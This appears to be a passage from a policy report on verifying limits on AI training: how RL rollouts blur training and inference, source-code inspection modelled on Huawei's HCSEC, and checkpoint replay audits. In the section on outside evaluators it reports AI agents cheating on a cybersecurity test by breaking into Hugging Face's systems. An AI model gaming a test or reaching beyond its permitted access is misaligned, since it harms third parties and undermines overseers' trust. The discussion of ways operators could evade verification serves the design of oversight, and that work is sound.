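The training method, GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt. In simplified form, the advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*,

where *r*ᵢ is its reward and *r̄* is the average reward for that prompt. If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.75, and each wrong one has −0.25. The optimizer makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing from them. Jaghouar and colleagues' software dropped such prompts and kept generating until it had a full batch of useful ones.

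Scoring can add more inference. *WAR* (2026) lists four kinds of scorer: rule-based checkers, sandboxes that run the model's code, separate reward models, and language models that act as judges. The reward models and judges run on AI chips and would look like serving in a trace.

### Shared chips and separate clusters

The two engines can take turns on the same chips or run side by side on different ones. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, released as verl, that supports both. When models share chips, they run one after another, because running them together could exhaust the chips' memory. Sharing chips means the new weights don't have to move far. But according to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it can also leave chips idle, force repeated switches between modes, and stop each engine from dividing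 the model among chips in the way that suits it best.

A few slow rollouts cause much of the idle time. If one answer in a batch is ten times longer than the rest, most of the chips finish early and wait. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running generation and training at the same time on separate groups of chips. When new weights are ready, a controller sends the serving engine an "update_weights" request. The engine interrupts its unfinished answers, loads the weights and resumes, so the start and end of one answer can come from different versions of the model. AReaL trained up to 2.77 times as fast as systems that alternate between generation and training.

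Training and serving can run in different buildings. In *INTELLECT-2*, the training engine ran on a trusted cluster, while volunteers around the world generated rollouts on their own chips. The training and serving engines were separate programs that exchanged only data and checkpoints. Sending 62 gigabytes of weights to all the volunteers took 14 minutes on average, but generation and training continued during the transfer.

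Companies have their own reasons to spread a job across clusters. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) observes that large jobs increasingly need more chips than a single cluster can offer, and that chips from several clusters are rarely all the same type. Generation mostly needs fast memory, while training mostly needs fast arithmetic, so an operator might sensibly use its older chips for rollouts. The cluster that holds them would then run only inference.

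RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a recent system that shows the current scale. In its main example, 32 NVIDIA GB300 chips generated rollouts and another 32 trained a model with 744 billion weights on them. The tasks were programming problems that the model solved at a command line, and the median step took 263 seconds. The generating chips held the model in an 8-bit format and the training chips in a 16-bit one, but Scher and Thiergart warn that number formats are not a reliable sign of training, since developers have also trained large models in 8 bits.

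### How much of the job is generation

Suppose a model with *N* weights generates *T* tokens and then trains on all of them. By the rule that inference takes 2*N* operations per token and training takes 6*N*, generation accounts for 2*NT* of the 8*NT* operations, or 25%.

Chip-time gives a very different figure. It is the number of operations divided by the speed the chip actually reaches, which is its peak speed *P* times its utilisation. Decode is limited by memory speed, so the illustrative utilisation figures used here are 5% for generation and 40% for training.

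- Generation: 2*NT* / 0.05*P* = 40*NT*/*P*
- Training: 6*NT* / 0.40*P* = 15*NT*/*P*

Generation therefore takes about 73% of chip-time (40 parts in 55), though it does only a quarter of the arithmetic. Published figures vary, partly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it measures | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Operations | 25% |
| Worked example | Chip-time | 73% |
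| *Laminar* | Execution time on reasoning tasks | Up to 83.1% |
| *AReaL* | Chips assigned | 75% |
| *Miles v0.1*, main example | Chips assigned | 50% |
| *INTELLECT-2* | Operations | About 80% |

The time and chip figures are broadly consistent with the example, but *INTELLECT-2*'s share of operations is more than three times as high. If training takes 6*N* operations per token, a ratio of four inference operations to one training operation implies that the trainer used only about one generated token in twelve. Filtering explains some of this, because the volunteers generated many answers that the trainer did not use. One in twelve still seems low for the settings Jaghouar and colleagues describe, so their figure may partly reflect the capacity of the volunteers' chips rather than the operations those chips performed. The researchers expect inference's share to rise further as models attempt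 harder tasks and succeed less often.

The difference matters for any rule that limits training by the number of operations. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations and the verifier counts only the training engine's operations, an operator with *INTELLECT-2*'s ratio could use 5 × 10²⁴ operations on the whole run and stay within the limit. An agreement therefore has to specify whether generation counts and, if so, whether rollouts the trainer discards count too.

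### What the records would show

Suppose the engineer with 512 chips now improves her model with reinforcement learning. If she runs generation and training on separate machines, using *AReaL*'s three-to-one split, 48 of her 64 machines generate rollouts and 16 train the model.

| Record | Engines share chips | Engines on separate chips |
|---|---|---|
| Job log | One job with one label | One job, or two, of which one resembles a service |
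| Imported packages | A serving engine and a training framework together | Possibly only one of them on each machine |
| Profiler trace | Long stretches of decode, then backward passes and updates | Only inference kernels on 48 machines, training on 16 |
| Network traffic | Mostly within the job's usual communication | New weights arriving at the serving engine every step or so |
| Storage | Checkpoints, and often rollouts with their scores | The same, but perhaps in another data centre |

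Fu and colleagues used Slurm to manage both the training and inference halves of their system, but a Slurm record would not show that three-quarters of the machines were doing inference. If the engineer labelled the job "inference", the label would be accurate for most of its chip-time.

A brief trace could mislead a verifier too. When the training and inference engines share chips and generation takes 73% of the time, a trace of a few seconds will most likely show only inference. The trace has to cover a full cycle, which took just over four minutes in the example from *Miles v0.1* and more than 20 minutes in *INTELLECT-2*.

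When the engines run on separate machines, a longer trace of one machine doesn't help, so the verifier has to look at more machines. If it picks five of the engineer's 64 machines at random, there is a 22% chance that all five are generating rollouts. With ten machines, the chance falls to about 4%. But if the 16 training machines are in another data centre, the verifier won't find any of them by checking machines here.

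### Signs that remain

Even a machine that only generates rollouts differs from an ordinary server, most clearly in that its weights keep changing. An ordinary service loads a model once and may keep it for weeks, whereas a serving engine in a reinforcement-learning job typically receives new weights after every training step. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a model with 70 billion weights, which needs a transfer of 140 gigabytes in every cycle. In an earlier system that used separate chips for training and generation, this transfer took up to 36.4% of the cycle.

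Better software has made the transfers shorter and sometimes smaller. When RadixArk sent a trillion-weight model, Kimi K2, to the serving engines, broadcasting the whole model took 53 seconds, while sending each chip only the parts it needed took 7 seconds. A third method sends only the bytes that changed since the previous step, through shared storage, so a network meter would record much less traffic. Low-rank adaptation also shrinks the transfers, because only the small set of added weights moves. A verifier should therefore look for regular transfers as well as large ones.

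An operator could send new weights less often, but long enough delays would eventually make the trained model worse. Fu and colleagues trained a small model with different limits on how many steps out of date its rollouts could be. On a set of competition maths problems, it scored 42.0 with no delay, 41.0 with a limit of eight steps, and 36.9 with no limit. A verifier should thus expect some delay, but a serving engine that kept the same weights throughout a long run would be much less useful to the trainer.

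Many systems already record weight versions. Each volunteer in *INTELLECT-2* computed a SHA-256 hash of the weights it had downloaded and compared it with one from the training cluster. Under a treaty, the operator could give the verifier a dated list of such hashes for every serving engine. A chat service might have one hash for the whole month, while an engine that generates rollouts could have hundreds or thousands. The list reveals nothing about the weights, but it shows how quickly a run is progressing. The operator could falsify the list, so the verifier would need to check some outputs by replaying them on the declared weights, and compare the dates with its own readings of network traffic.

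The optimizer's state is strong evidence of training, because serving doesn't need it. For each weight, the usual optimizer keeps two running averages and a high-precision copy, which together take 12 bytes. For the model with 744 billion weights, this comes to 8.9 terabytes, compared with about 0.7 terabytes for the 8-bit copy that generates rollouts. In RadixArk's example, the state didn't fit in the chips' memory, so the software moved it to and from local disks, where an inspector could look for it. Low-rank adaptation makes this state much smaller too.

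Stored rollouts are also fairly distinctive. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer receives each rollout as a list of token IDs, with the model version that generated each token and the probability it gave that token at the time. Operators logging customer conversations have little reason to record a model version for every token, or a reward. But these records may not last long. Fu and colleagues' system uses each rollout only once, and *INTELLECT-2*'s relay servers kept only the last five sets of weights. An agreement would have to require operators to keep samples, or at least daily hashes and totals.

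Reward code is weaker evidence, because developers use much the same code to evaluate finished models. It may also be what the operator least wants to reveal. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of the model's post-training gains to better data and training environments, which include the tasks and the means of checking answers, rather than to new algorithms. A competitor with the reward code and a collection of rollouts could copy much of this work. Hashes of weights, optimizer files and totals of rollouts would reveal far less, so a verifier should ask for those first and inspect the reward code later, on a machine that both sides trust.

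Physical evidence may help when the training and serving engines share chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) finds that a single optimizer update can remain visible amid inference, at least in the configurations tested. Looking for optimizer updates wouldn't expose a cluster that only generates rollouts, because no optimizer runs there.

### Classifying the whole pipeline

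One response is to count an entire pipeline as training, including the chips that generate rollouts, if it changes any model's weights. The operator then gains nothing by labeling most of the job as inference or by moving generation to another cluster, and the verifier doesn't have to divide a mixed job into parts.

Scher and Thiergart's proposal to monitor a chip's memory for repeated changes to the weights also fits this rule. They rate it as moderately feasible and less than three years away. They suggest it for recognising training, but it should also flag most chips that generate rollouts, since those chips keep receiving new weights. With low-rank adaptation, the monitor would have to include the added weights, because the original model stays the same on every serving engine.

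It is hard to decide where the training pipeline ends. In on-policy distillation, one of the methods in *Miles v0.1*, a student model generates answers and a stronger teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. The student is trained on the difference between the teacher's probabilities and its own. The teacher can run on a separate server and its weights never change, so its memory use would look like that of an ordinary inference server, even though the training depends on it.

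DeepSeek's pipeline includes work that is even further from the optimizer. Before training begins, AI agents build programming tasks, other agents attempt them, and another agent inspects the results. The company also invites employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their normal work, and turns some of the sessions they return into training environments. It seems reasonable to count the agents' work as part of training. Counting every session with a partner would be harder to justify, because almost any company that learns from its users would then have to count all of its serving as training.

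An agreement could count chips as part of a training pipeline if they directly receive weights from a trainer, or send it rollouts or scores, within an agreed period. The teacher's server would then count, but the chips that served a customer's conversation would not count if a developer turned it into a training task a year later. An operator could get around any fixed period by having a model write a large stock of training text and waiting to use it.

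The verifier also has to find out which clusters are connected, and a job that spans several may cross borders or involve more than one company. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that fully asynchronous training makes it easier to spread a run over several data centres, because the training and serving sides can exchange weights less often. An inspector with access to only one site would see only that site's part of the exchange.

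### A separate category for generation

The alternative is to treat generation for training as a third category, alongside training and serving. The operator would declare how many chip-hours went into each, and the agreement could set a different limit for each. The rule would cover a cluster that generates training text with a fixed model, even if the training happens in another country. Governments could also permit ordinary serving without permitting unlimited rollouts.

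Generation for training is defined by its purpose, which a verifier can't determine from the kernels. The chips do the same work when they generate answers for customers. The verifier would instead need to compare the tokens a cluster generated with those in its request logs. Tokens missing from the logs would count as generation for training unless the operator could explain them, for example as internal testing.

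Outputs can also change purpose after they are generated. A company may serve a customer today and train on the conversation next month, so a declaration that was accurate at the time would become wrong. The agreement could require the operator to correct earlier declarations whenever it trains on old outputs. To check the corrections, the verifier would need access to the training data, which is far more sensitive than a count of tokens.

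The first rule is easier to verify while weights and rollouts move between the engines, because the transfers leave records on both sides. The separate category is more useful for stored text and for teachers whose weights stay fixed. An agreement could reasonably use both, as long as it didn't count the same chip-hours twice.

Baker and colleagues' possible checks on inference include a requirement that any model used on a large scale have a declared training history. Either rule would benefit from this requirement. In reinforcement learning, it would apply to every version of the weights that a serving engine loads. If a new version arrives every few minutes, the operator would have to identify the training step that produced it and the cluster where that step ran, even if the inspector can visit only the cluster that generates the rollouts.

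## Reading proprietary code: the Huawei centre and the EU AI Act

Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it. A verifier who could read an operator's source code might settle questions that logs and traces leave open, such as whether a serving engine accepts new weights from a trainer. American export licences for supercomputers provided for program inspection. But an AI developer has far more to lose from inspection than a weather centre did, and the verifier may work for a rival state.

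The British government faced a similar problem with Huawei, a Chinese company that is one of the world's largest telecommunications suppliers, and published detailed reports on the inspection of Huawei's code.

### Huawei's centre in Banbury

In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. The government wanted to limit any risk to critical infrastructure from the Huawei equipment in British operators' networks. Security specialists at the centre examined the products that Huawei sold to those operators.

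Huawei owned the centre, but its permanent staff needed the same British security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they received it. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. The centre held the source code in a building that both British security officials and Huawei's headquarters had approved.

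The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority, chaired the Oversight Board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters each year, including its budget, hiring and reporting.

In 2018, the centre completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions.

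Analysts also found misleading function names, which matter more for AI code. Huawei's rules told programmers to use safe versions of certain memory functions, but some definitions attached a safe function's name to an unsafe one. A reviewer who trusted the name would have wrongly concluded that the code used the safe version. In training code, a function called "evaluate" could likewise contain an optimizer update, so a reviewer has to trace each important name back to its definition.

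Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quotes the NCSC as saying that it did not believe the defects came from Chinese state interference. But this view covered only the defects that analysts had found. In code with so many ordinary mistakes, they could easily take a deliberate flaw for an accidental one.

### Binary equivalence

Network equipment runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. An inspector can therefore learn about the equipment from the source only if the installed binary was built from it. To check this, the centre tried to build each product from the code it held and compare the result with the version Huawei had released. The Oversight Board called this binary equivalence, because the two files had to be equivalent but not identical.

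The first attempt, in 2011, failed because the centre did not have all the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) later explained that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei sent all the code again in 2017. The board noted in its 2018 report that every new package contained more code than before.

So analysts had spent years reviewing incomplete code, apparently because of how Huawei prepared its deliveries. An AI operator could similarly hand over only the serving code from a program that can also train models. A reviewer who only read the files might miss the gap, but would be more likely to find it by trying to build and run the program.

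Even with all the code, the centre struggled to reproduce Huawei's binaries. The machines that built the software contained leftovers from earlier builds, some compilers could give different results from the same source, and components with the same version number differed. After much work, one of four pilot products could be built repeatedly from source. No British operator could deploy that version, because it depended on other versions that weren't available in their networks.

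The centre verified eight product builds in 2019, but the HCSEC Oversight Board described binary equivalence as still "a bespoke project", and the NCSC doubted that Huawei could sustain it. Britain's four operators also used five very different versions of the same 5G base station, so the centre had to analyse different code for each operator.

The Board offered only "limited assurance" about the equipment during these years. An inspector can learn a lot from source code without being able to vouch for what is installed.

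In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations. The listing also covered the centre and delayed some of its purchases of evaluation tools. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes how the centre moved to a new company that was not on the list in November 2020 so that it could continue its work.

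The United States tightened its rules again in 2020, and the NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance for some products. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* sets out the eventual requirements, including the removal of Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. An AI agreement that relied on a similar centre would need to protect its supply of tools and equipment from unrelated trade disputes.

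### How reproducible builds help

A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and settings always give the same binary, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often aren't, because a compiler may insert the current date or a folder name into the binary, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. Developers can prevent most of these differences by setting a constant date, sorting the files, specifying the exact version of every tool and starting each build on a clean machine.

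The reviewer can then simply build the program and compare its SHA-256 hash with that of the installed file. If the hashes match, the files are identical, so nobody has to decide whether small differences are harmless. The reviewer can also take the hash out of the building and use it later to check the program on a cluster, without keeping any of the source code.

A matching hash doesn't show that the code is safe or follows the rules. The verifier also needs to check the build tools, because a tampered compiler could insert the same hidden function in both copies. The verifier should supply the compiler or get it from an independent source. Showing that a cluster has loaded the matching file requires attested software.

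Reproducible builds also help honest developers trace a fault to the exact code that caused it. The NCSC regarded a reliable link between source and binary as a normal by-product of modern software engineering. If a developer already has that link, an agreement would add little to its costs.

### What training code would show

Most training programs are Python scripts, so a reviewer can compare their hashes without building anything. But the container around a script also holds compiled software, including PyTorch, the operator's own kernels and the chip vendor's libraries. The operator could make its part of the container reproducible. The reviewer could check the vendor's closed libraries by comparing their hashes with those of copies obtained from the vendor. Some kernels are compiled only after the program starts, so the reviewer would have to check their source and the compiler instead.

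Suppose a reviewer reads the files behind the engineer's training job on 512 chips.

| File | What a reviewer could establish | What depends on the run |
|---|---|---|
| Main program | Whether it contains a loss, backward pass and optimizer, and when it saves weights | Which parts of the program run, and which weights are frozen |
| Configuration | Planned model size, batch size and number of steps | Any values the engineer overrides at launch |
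| Data loader | Expected format, such as plain text or rollouts with rewards | The files in the storage location it reads |
| Launch script | Planned number of machines, container and configuration file | Whether the engineer used this script at all |

The configuration is especially useful because the reviewer can compare it with other records. If it specifies a model with 70 billion weights, 4.8 million tokens per step and 95,000 steps, the planned run covers 456 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the run would take about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, which agrees with the earlier estimate from the job log.

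The engineer could double the number of steps with one command-line option, without changing the configuration file. The job would then take about 22 days on the same chips, and the log and the electricity meter would both show the longer run. Other changes would be harder to notice, such as a change to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. If the learning rate is zero, the optimizer runs but the weights stay the same, so identical code can train a model or leave it unchanged.

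An agreement could require each program to write out its complete settings when it starts, after applying every override, and to save them with a hash of the code. The operator would commit to this record along with the job log. The record could still be false, so the verifier would need to re-run some of the work to check it.

To verify the claim that a cluster only serves models, the reviewer has to establish that the approved programs can't train them. This is easiest with a small serving program that has no backward pass, can't load extra code while running and accepts new weights only through a recorded procedure. A general research program would probably fail this test even if the operator used it only for serving. The operator might accept a restricted program on its serving clusters in exchange for fewer inspections.

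Reviewing a research cluster would take much more work. The NCSC aimed to have each relevant Huawei product evaluated at least once every two years, while an AI developer may change its training code every day. A verifier could review the whole program once and then concentrate on changes to the optimizer, the handling of weights and the code that loads other code. If the operator committed to a hash of every version it ran, the verifier could inspect older versions too.

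The verifier, rather than the operator, should choose what to inspect. In 2021 the Oversight Board insisted that the NCSC be free to decide which products the centre analysed, after a contractual matter had limited that freedom in practice. During an earlier NCSC visit to Shanghai, Huawei presented its process for managing software components, with some evidence that its engineers followed it. NCSC staff then picked OpenSSL and had specific queries run on the live development database, which showed that Huawei permitted an unmanageable number of versions, some with known vulnerabilities.

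### Giving access without giving the code away

A permanent reading room on the operator's premises most closely resembles the Huawei centre. Reviewers could learn the code over several years and return to earlier questions. They would need computers that can search, build and test the code, because the Huawei centre's analysts could not have handled the company's products without automated tools. The operator could search reviewers on their way out and keep the computers off the internet, but it couldn't stop reviewers from remembering a new training method.

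Rival AI powers would find it harder to agree to vetting by only one side. British clearance reassured the British government about the staff, while Huawei relied on the building's security and its ownership of the centre to protect its code. An AI developer might demand a say over the reviewers, or limits on where they could work next. Either condition would shrink an already small group of qualified people.

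Scher and Thiergart's proposal for temporary code access would expose less. Inspectors would see the code for a limited time, and the operator could restrict them to the programs behind selected jobs. But a short visit favours an operator that has prepared. The operator should have to commit to its code before it learns which jobs the inspectors chose, and the visit should be long enough for the inspectors to build the programs. The Huawei centre's experience suggests that building the code could take longer than reading it if the operator's tools are in poor order.

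With automated review, no person from the other side would see the code. Both sides would agree on a reviewing program and run it on a machine they trust, which would release only the answer to an agreed question. The question might be whether a serving program can reach an optimizer update, or whether the program's hash matches the declared one. A fixed analysis tool could answer simple questions like these. An AI model could examine more of the code, but it might miss something or be misled by comments written to deceive it. The two sides should first test the reviewer on programs with known training functions hidden in them.

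At one bit each, 1,000 yes-or-no answers a day would total 3.75 kilobytes in 30 days, which is within the range that Baker and colleagues consider risky. An agreement should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the length of each answer.

It makes sense to start with automated checks and have people read the code only when the results are unclear. This keeps most of the code private most of the time. Reviewers still need access for the unclear cases, because otherwise an operator could avoid scrutiny by writing code that the tool can't analyse.

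Reviewers will also find security flaws, as the Huawei centre did, and the agreement should specify whom they tell. The centre normally sent its results to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. For a flaw of national significance, it could delay giving Huawei the details while Britain assessed the risk, and it did so in 2019. AI developers would probably object to a rule that let a rival government learn about flaws in their code before they did.

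### Legal powers over code in 2026

The European Union already has a legal power to demand source code from AI developers. Under the AI Act, its main law on AI, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, these evaluations can check whether a developer complies with the law or investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an online interface or other technical means, including source code.

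Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission's AI Office gained this power. On the same day, the Office gained powers to demand documentation and to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the evaluations work. The European Commission must specify what access it wants, under which conditions and by when. It may ask for access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The access can include every level that the developer's own employees have, and may go further. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators look at, which would prevent the developer from learning which parts of the code interested them.

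The regulation also protects developers. Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain adequate security. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert.

These powers would help a verifier learn how a particular model works or how its developer trained it. They are less suited to establishing everything a cluster did, because they apply to a model and its provider. The regulation lists source code but doesn't specify training code, so a developer might argue that an evaluation of a finished model doesn't require it. Access to the hosting infrastructure could cover the machines that serve the model but not the cluster that trained it.

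Trade agreements can limit how broadly governments may demand source code. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement forbids the parties to require access to source code as a condition for selling or using software from another party. It makes an exception for regulators and courts that need the code for a specific investigation or inspection, provided they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. An inspection of one suspicious cluster would fit that exception much better than a rule requiring every foreign developer to deposit its code with the government. A new AI treaty between countries with such commitments should state whether the treaty or the trade agreement takes precedence.

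### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies have let outsiders examine internal records without a legal order. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, documented the incident together.

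METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Investigators can therefore reconstruct a complicated series of events from a company's records. But METR was investigating a known incident, so it knew what to look for, and the company had already admitted that something had gone wrong.

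In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms Anthropic announced the following month. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

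The restriction on architecture would seriously hinder a review of training code, because the code normally defines the model's layers and how they connect. METR could still learn a good deal about what Anthropic's clusters do from documents, internal systems and conversations with staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports, which METR can publicly question, but it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices.

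On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists source code, model checkpoints and training data among the resources evaluators may receive, depending on what each evaluation needs. That could give an evaluator more access to code than METR has at Anthropic. However, thezvi argues that the OpenAI agreements fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Evaluators who must justify each request will find it harder to discover a program that nobody has told them about.

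Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how much a verifier may depend on staff as well as code. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Employees also have to feel able to talk to reviewers. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who fear the same outcome may be less willing to tell a reviewer that the cluster runs a different version of the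 code from the one shown.

The companies choose these evaluators and negotiate their access, so the arrangements would not satisfy a rival government, but they could still provide useful practical experience. An evaluator with access to source code could ask to build a serving container, compare its hash with that of the container on a working cluster, and publish how long the check took and what prevented it from succeeding.

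## Declared training code and checkpoints: checking by replay

An operator may run exactly the code a reviewer approved, but on undeclared data or with undeclared settings. A verifier can test for this by replaying a few training steps from a saved state of the model and comparing the result with the next state the operator recorded.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system of this kind for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. At random times, firmware on each AI chip would briefly pause the chip and copy the weights in its memory to ordinary storage. It would also save a hash of the copy where only the firmware can write. The times must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in different weights just before each snapshot. An inspector would later read the hash from the chip and ask the operator to account for it.

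The operator would answer with a training transcript, which contains the run's settings (including the random seed), the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints. The settings and data almost entirely determine the weights. Shavit therefore thinks it plausible that an operator would find it very hard to construct a false history that ends in the same millions of weights.

Checking would be simpler on a cluster that only serves models, because every snapshot should match part of a declared model whose weights never change. The verifier could compare hashes without retraining anything. The firmware would still need to identify which region of memory holds the weights, which varies by program. Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, so some chips would have to be exempt at first.

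### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a hidden run uses a share *u* of the operator's chips for *D* days, and each chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average. In simplified form, Shavit's calculation gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from that run as

*q* = *u*(1 − e^(−*fD*)).

To find at least one such chip with probability *p*, the verifier has to inspect

*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

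chips. If the engineer's 512 chips belonged to a stock of 100,000, and each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, *q* for her 11-day run would be 0.34%. The verifier would have to inspect about 670 chips for a 90% chance of finding the run.

Shavit estimates that with 100,000 H100s, a verifier would need 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ operations, it would need about 24,300. He assumes that the chips run at full theoretical speed, which means a hidden run uses fewer chips and is harder to find. Even so, the method suits very large runs better than fine-tuning.

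### From proof-of-learning to sealed records

Shavit took the replay step from proof-of-learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves. The developer saves checkpoints every *k* steps. A verifier checks that the starting weights look random, chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and retrains only the steps between them. It accepts a pair if its own result, *W*′, is close enough to the recorded one, *W*:

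‖*W* − *W*′‖ < *ε*.

The tolerance, *ε*, allows for small numerical differences between one run and another.

Verifying an agreement on AI is harder than settling a dispute over ownership. In an ownership dispute, the cheat has only the finished model, but an operator who breaks a treaty knows the model's real history and might spend more on a false transcript than it spent on the original training. Shavit defined a good protocol by the longest time the verifier's check can take and the shortest time in which anyone could produce a false transcript that passes. He left the protocol itself to future research. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud took up the question later in 2023 with proof-of-training-data, which aims to establish what data produced a set of weights.

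Researchers found that an operator could pass the checks in some of these early schemes without training honestly. Later designs therefore require the operator to commit to more of the record before the verifier chooses what to check, and some require the replay to match the record exactly instead of closely.

Shavit had already suggested a few such constraints. One would require the operator to generate the starting weights from a short seed with a known program, which would stop it from declaring one long run as several short ones. Another would require it to commit to the settings and data order before training starts, when it doesn't yet know what weights the snapshots will capture. The second constraint doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the rollouts don't exist before training starts. An operator could instead commit to each batch of rollouts before training on it, along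 with the weight version that produced each token.

### What checkpoints show on their own

A verifier can learn something from checkpoints before replaying any of them, because training saves far more data than serving needs. For a model with 70 billion weights, a full checkpoint might contain the following:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights, enough to serve the model | 2 | 140 GB |
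| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB |
| Optimizer's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 14 | 980 GB |

Some programs leave out the 16-bit weights, which they can recreate from the 32-bit copy, and save 840 GB.

The engineer's run took 95,000 steps of about ten seconds each. If her program saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, it would write almost a terabyte to storage every 2.8 hours. A serving cluster would write nothing comparable. If replay shows that a step takes ten seconds, but checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart are 5.6 hours apart, the operator has to explain what the chips did for half of that time.

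All 95 checkpoints would fill 93 terabytes, so the program might well keep only the latest few, and the engineer might delete those after exporting the finished model. The remaining 140 GB file would look the same as a downloaded model. An agreement could require the operator to record a hash of every checkpoint before deleting it, and to keep a full copy at agreed intervals. If the training is exactly repeatable, the operator can regenerate a deleted checkpoint from an earlier one, and its hash will match the recorded one if the checkpoint is correct.

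Large checkpoints are also usually spread over many files. If each of the 512 chips saved its own share, the largest file would be about 2 GB, and a search for terabyte-sized files would find nothing. The verifier would have to add up the sizes of the files from the same step. It would also need a list of those files, with a hash for each, because one missing file can make the checkpoint impossible to restore.

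Low-rank adaptation produces much smaller checkpoints than full training, so a verifier who looked only for large files would miss it. When Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model this way in *REPLAYAUDIT*, each checkpoint took up 61 MB, compared with roughly 100 GB for full training. File sizes also can't prove that training took place, since an operator could fill the files with anything, so the verifier has to test their contents.

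### ReplayAudit, step by step

Xia and colleagues' system, from November 2026, is designed to let customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model check whether the provider did the work. In an agreement between rivals, the operator would take the provider's role. An audit has five stages.

1. **Commit.** Before training, the two sides fix hashes of the base model, the settings and the dataset. During training, the operator hashes a record of every step, including the state before and after, the batch of data, the loss and the size of the weight update. Each record also contains a hash that links it to the previous one. The operator saves a full checkpoint every few steps.
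2. **Seal.** After the last step, the operator hands over a final set of hashes that covers all the records.
3. **Challenge.** The verifier picks steps at random. The full protocol takes the random value from a public source that publishes it only after the seal. The version that Xia and colleagues tested generated it locally.
4. **Restore.** For each chosen step, the operator supplies the last checkpoint before it. If the program saves every *g* steps, the checkpoint for step *i* is at step *g* × ⌊(*i* − 1)/*g*⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For step 34 with *g* = 5, this is step 30.
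5. **Recompute.** The verifier runs the training from there to the chosen step and compares its results with the records. Every bit has to match.

Besides the usual contents, the checkpoint has to include the point reached in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generator, because both affect the next step.

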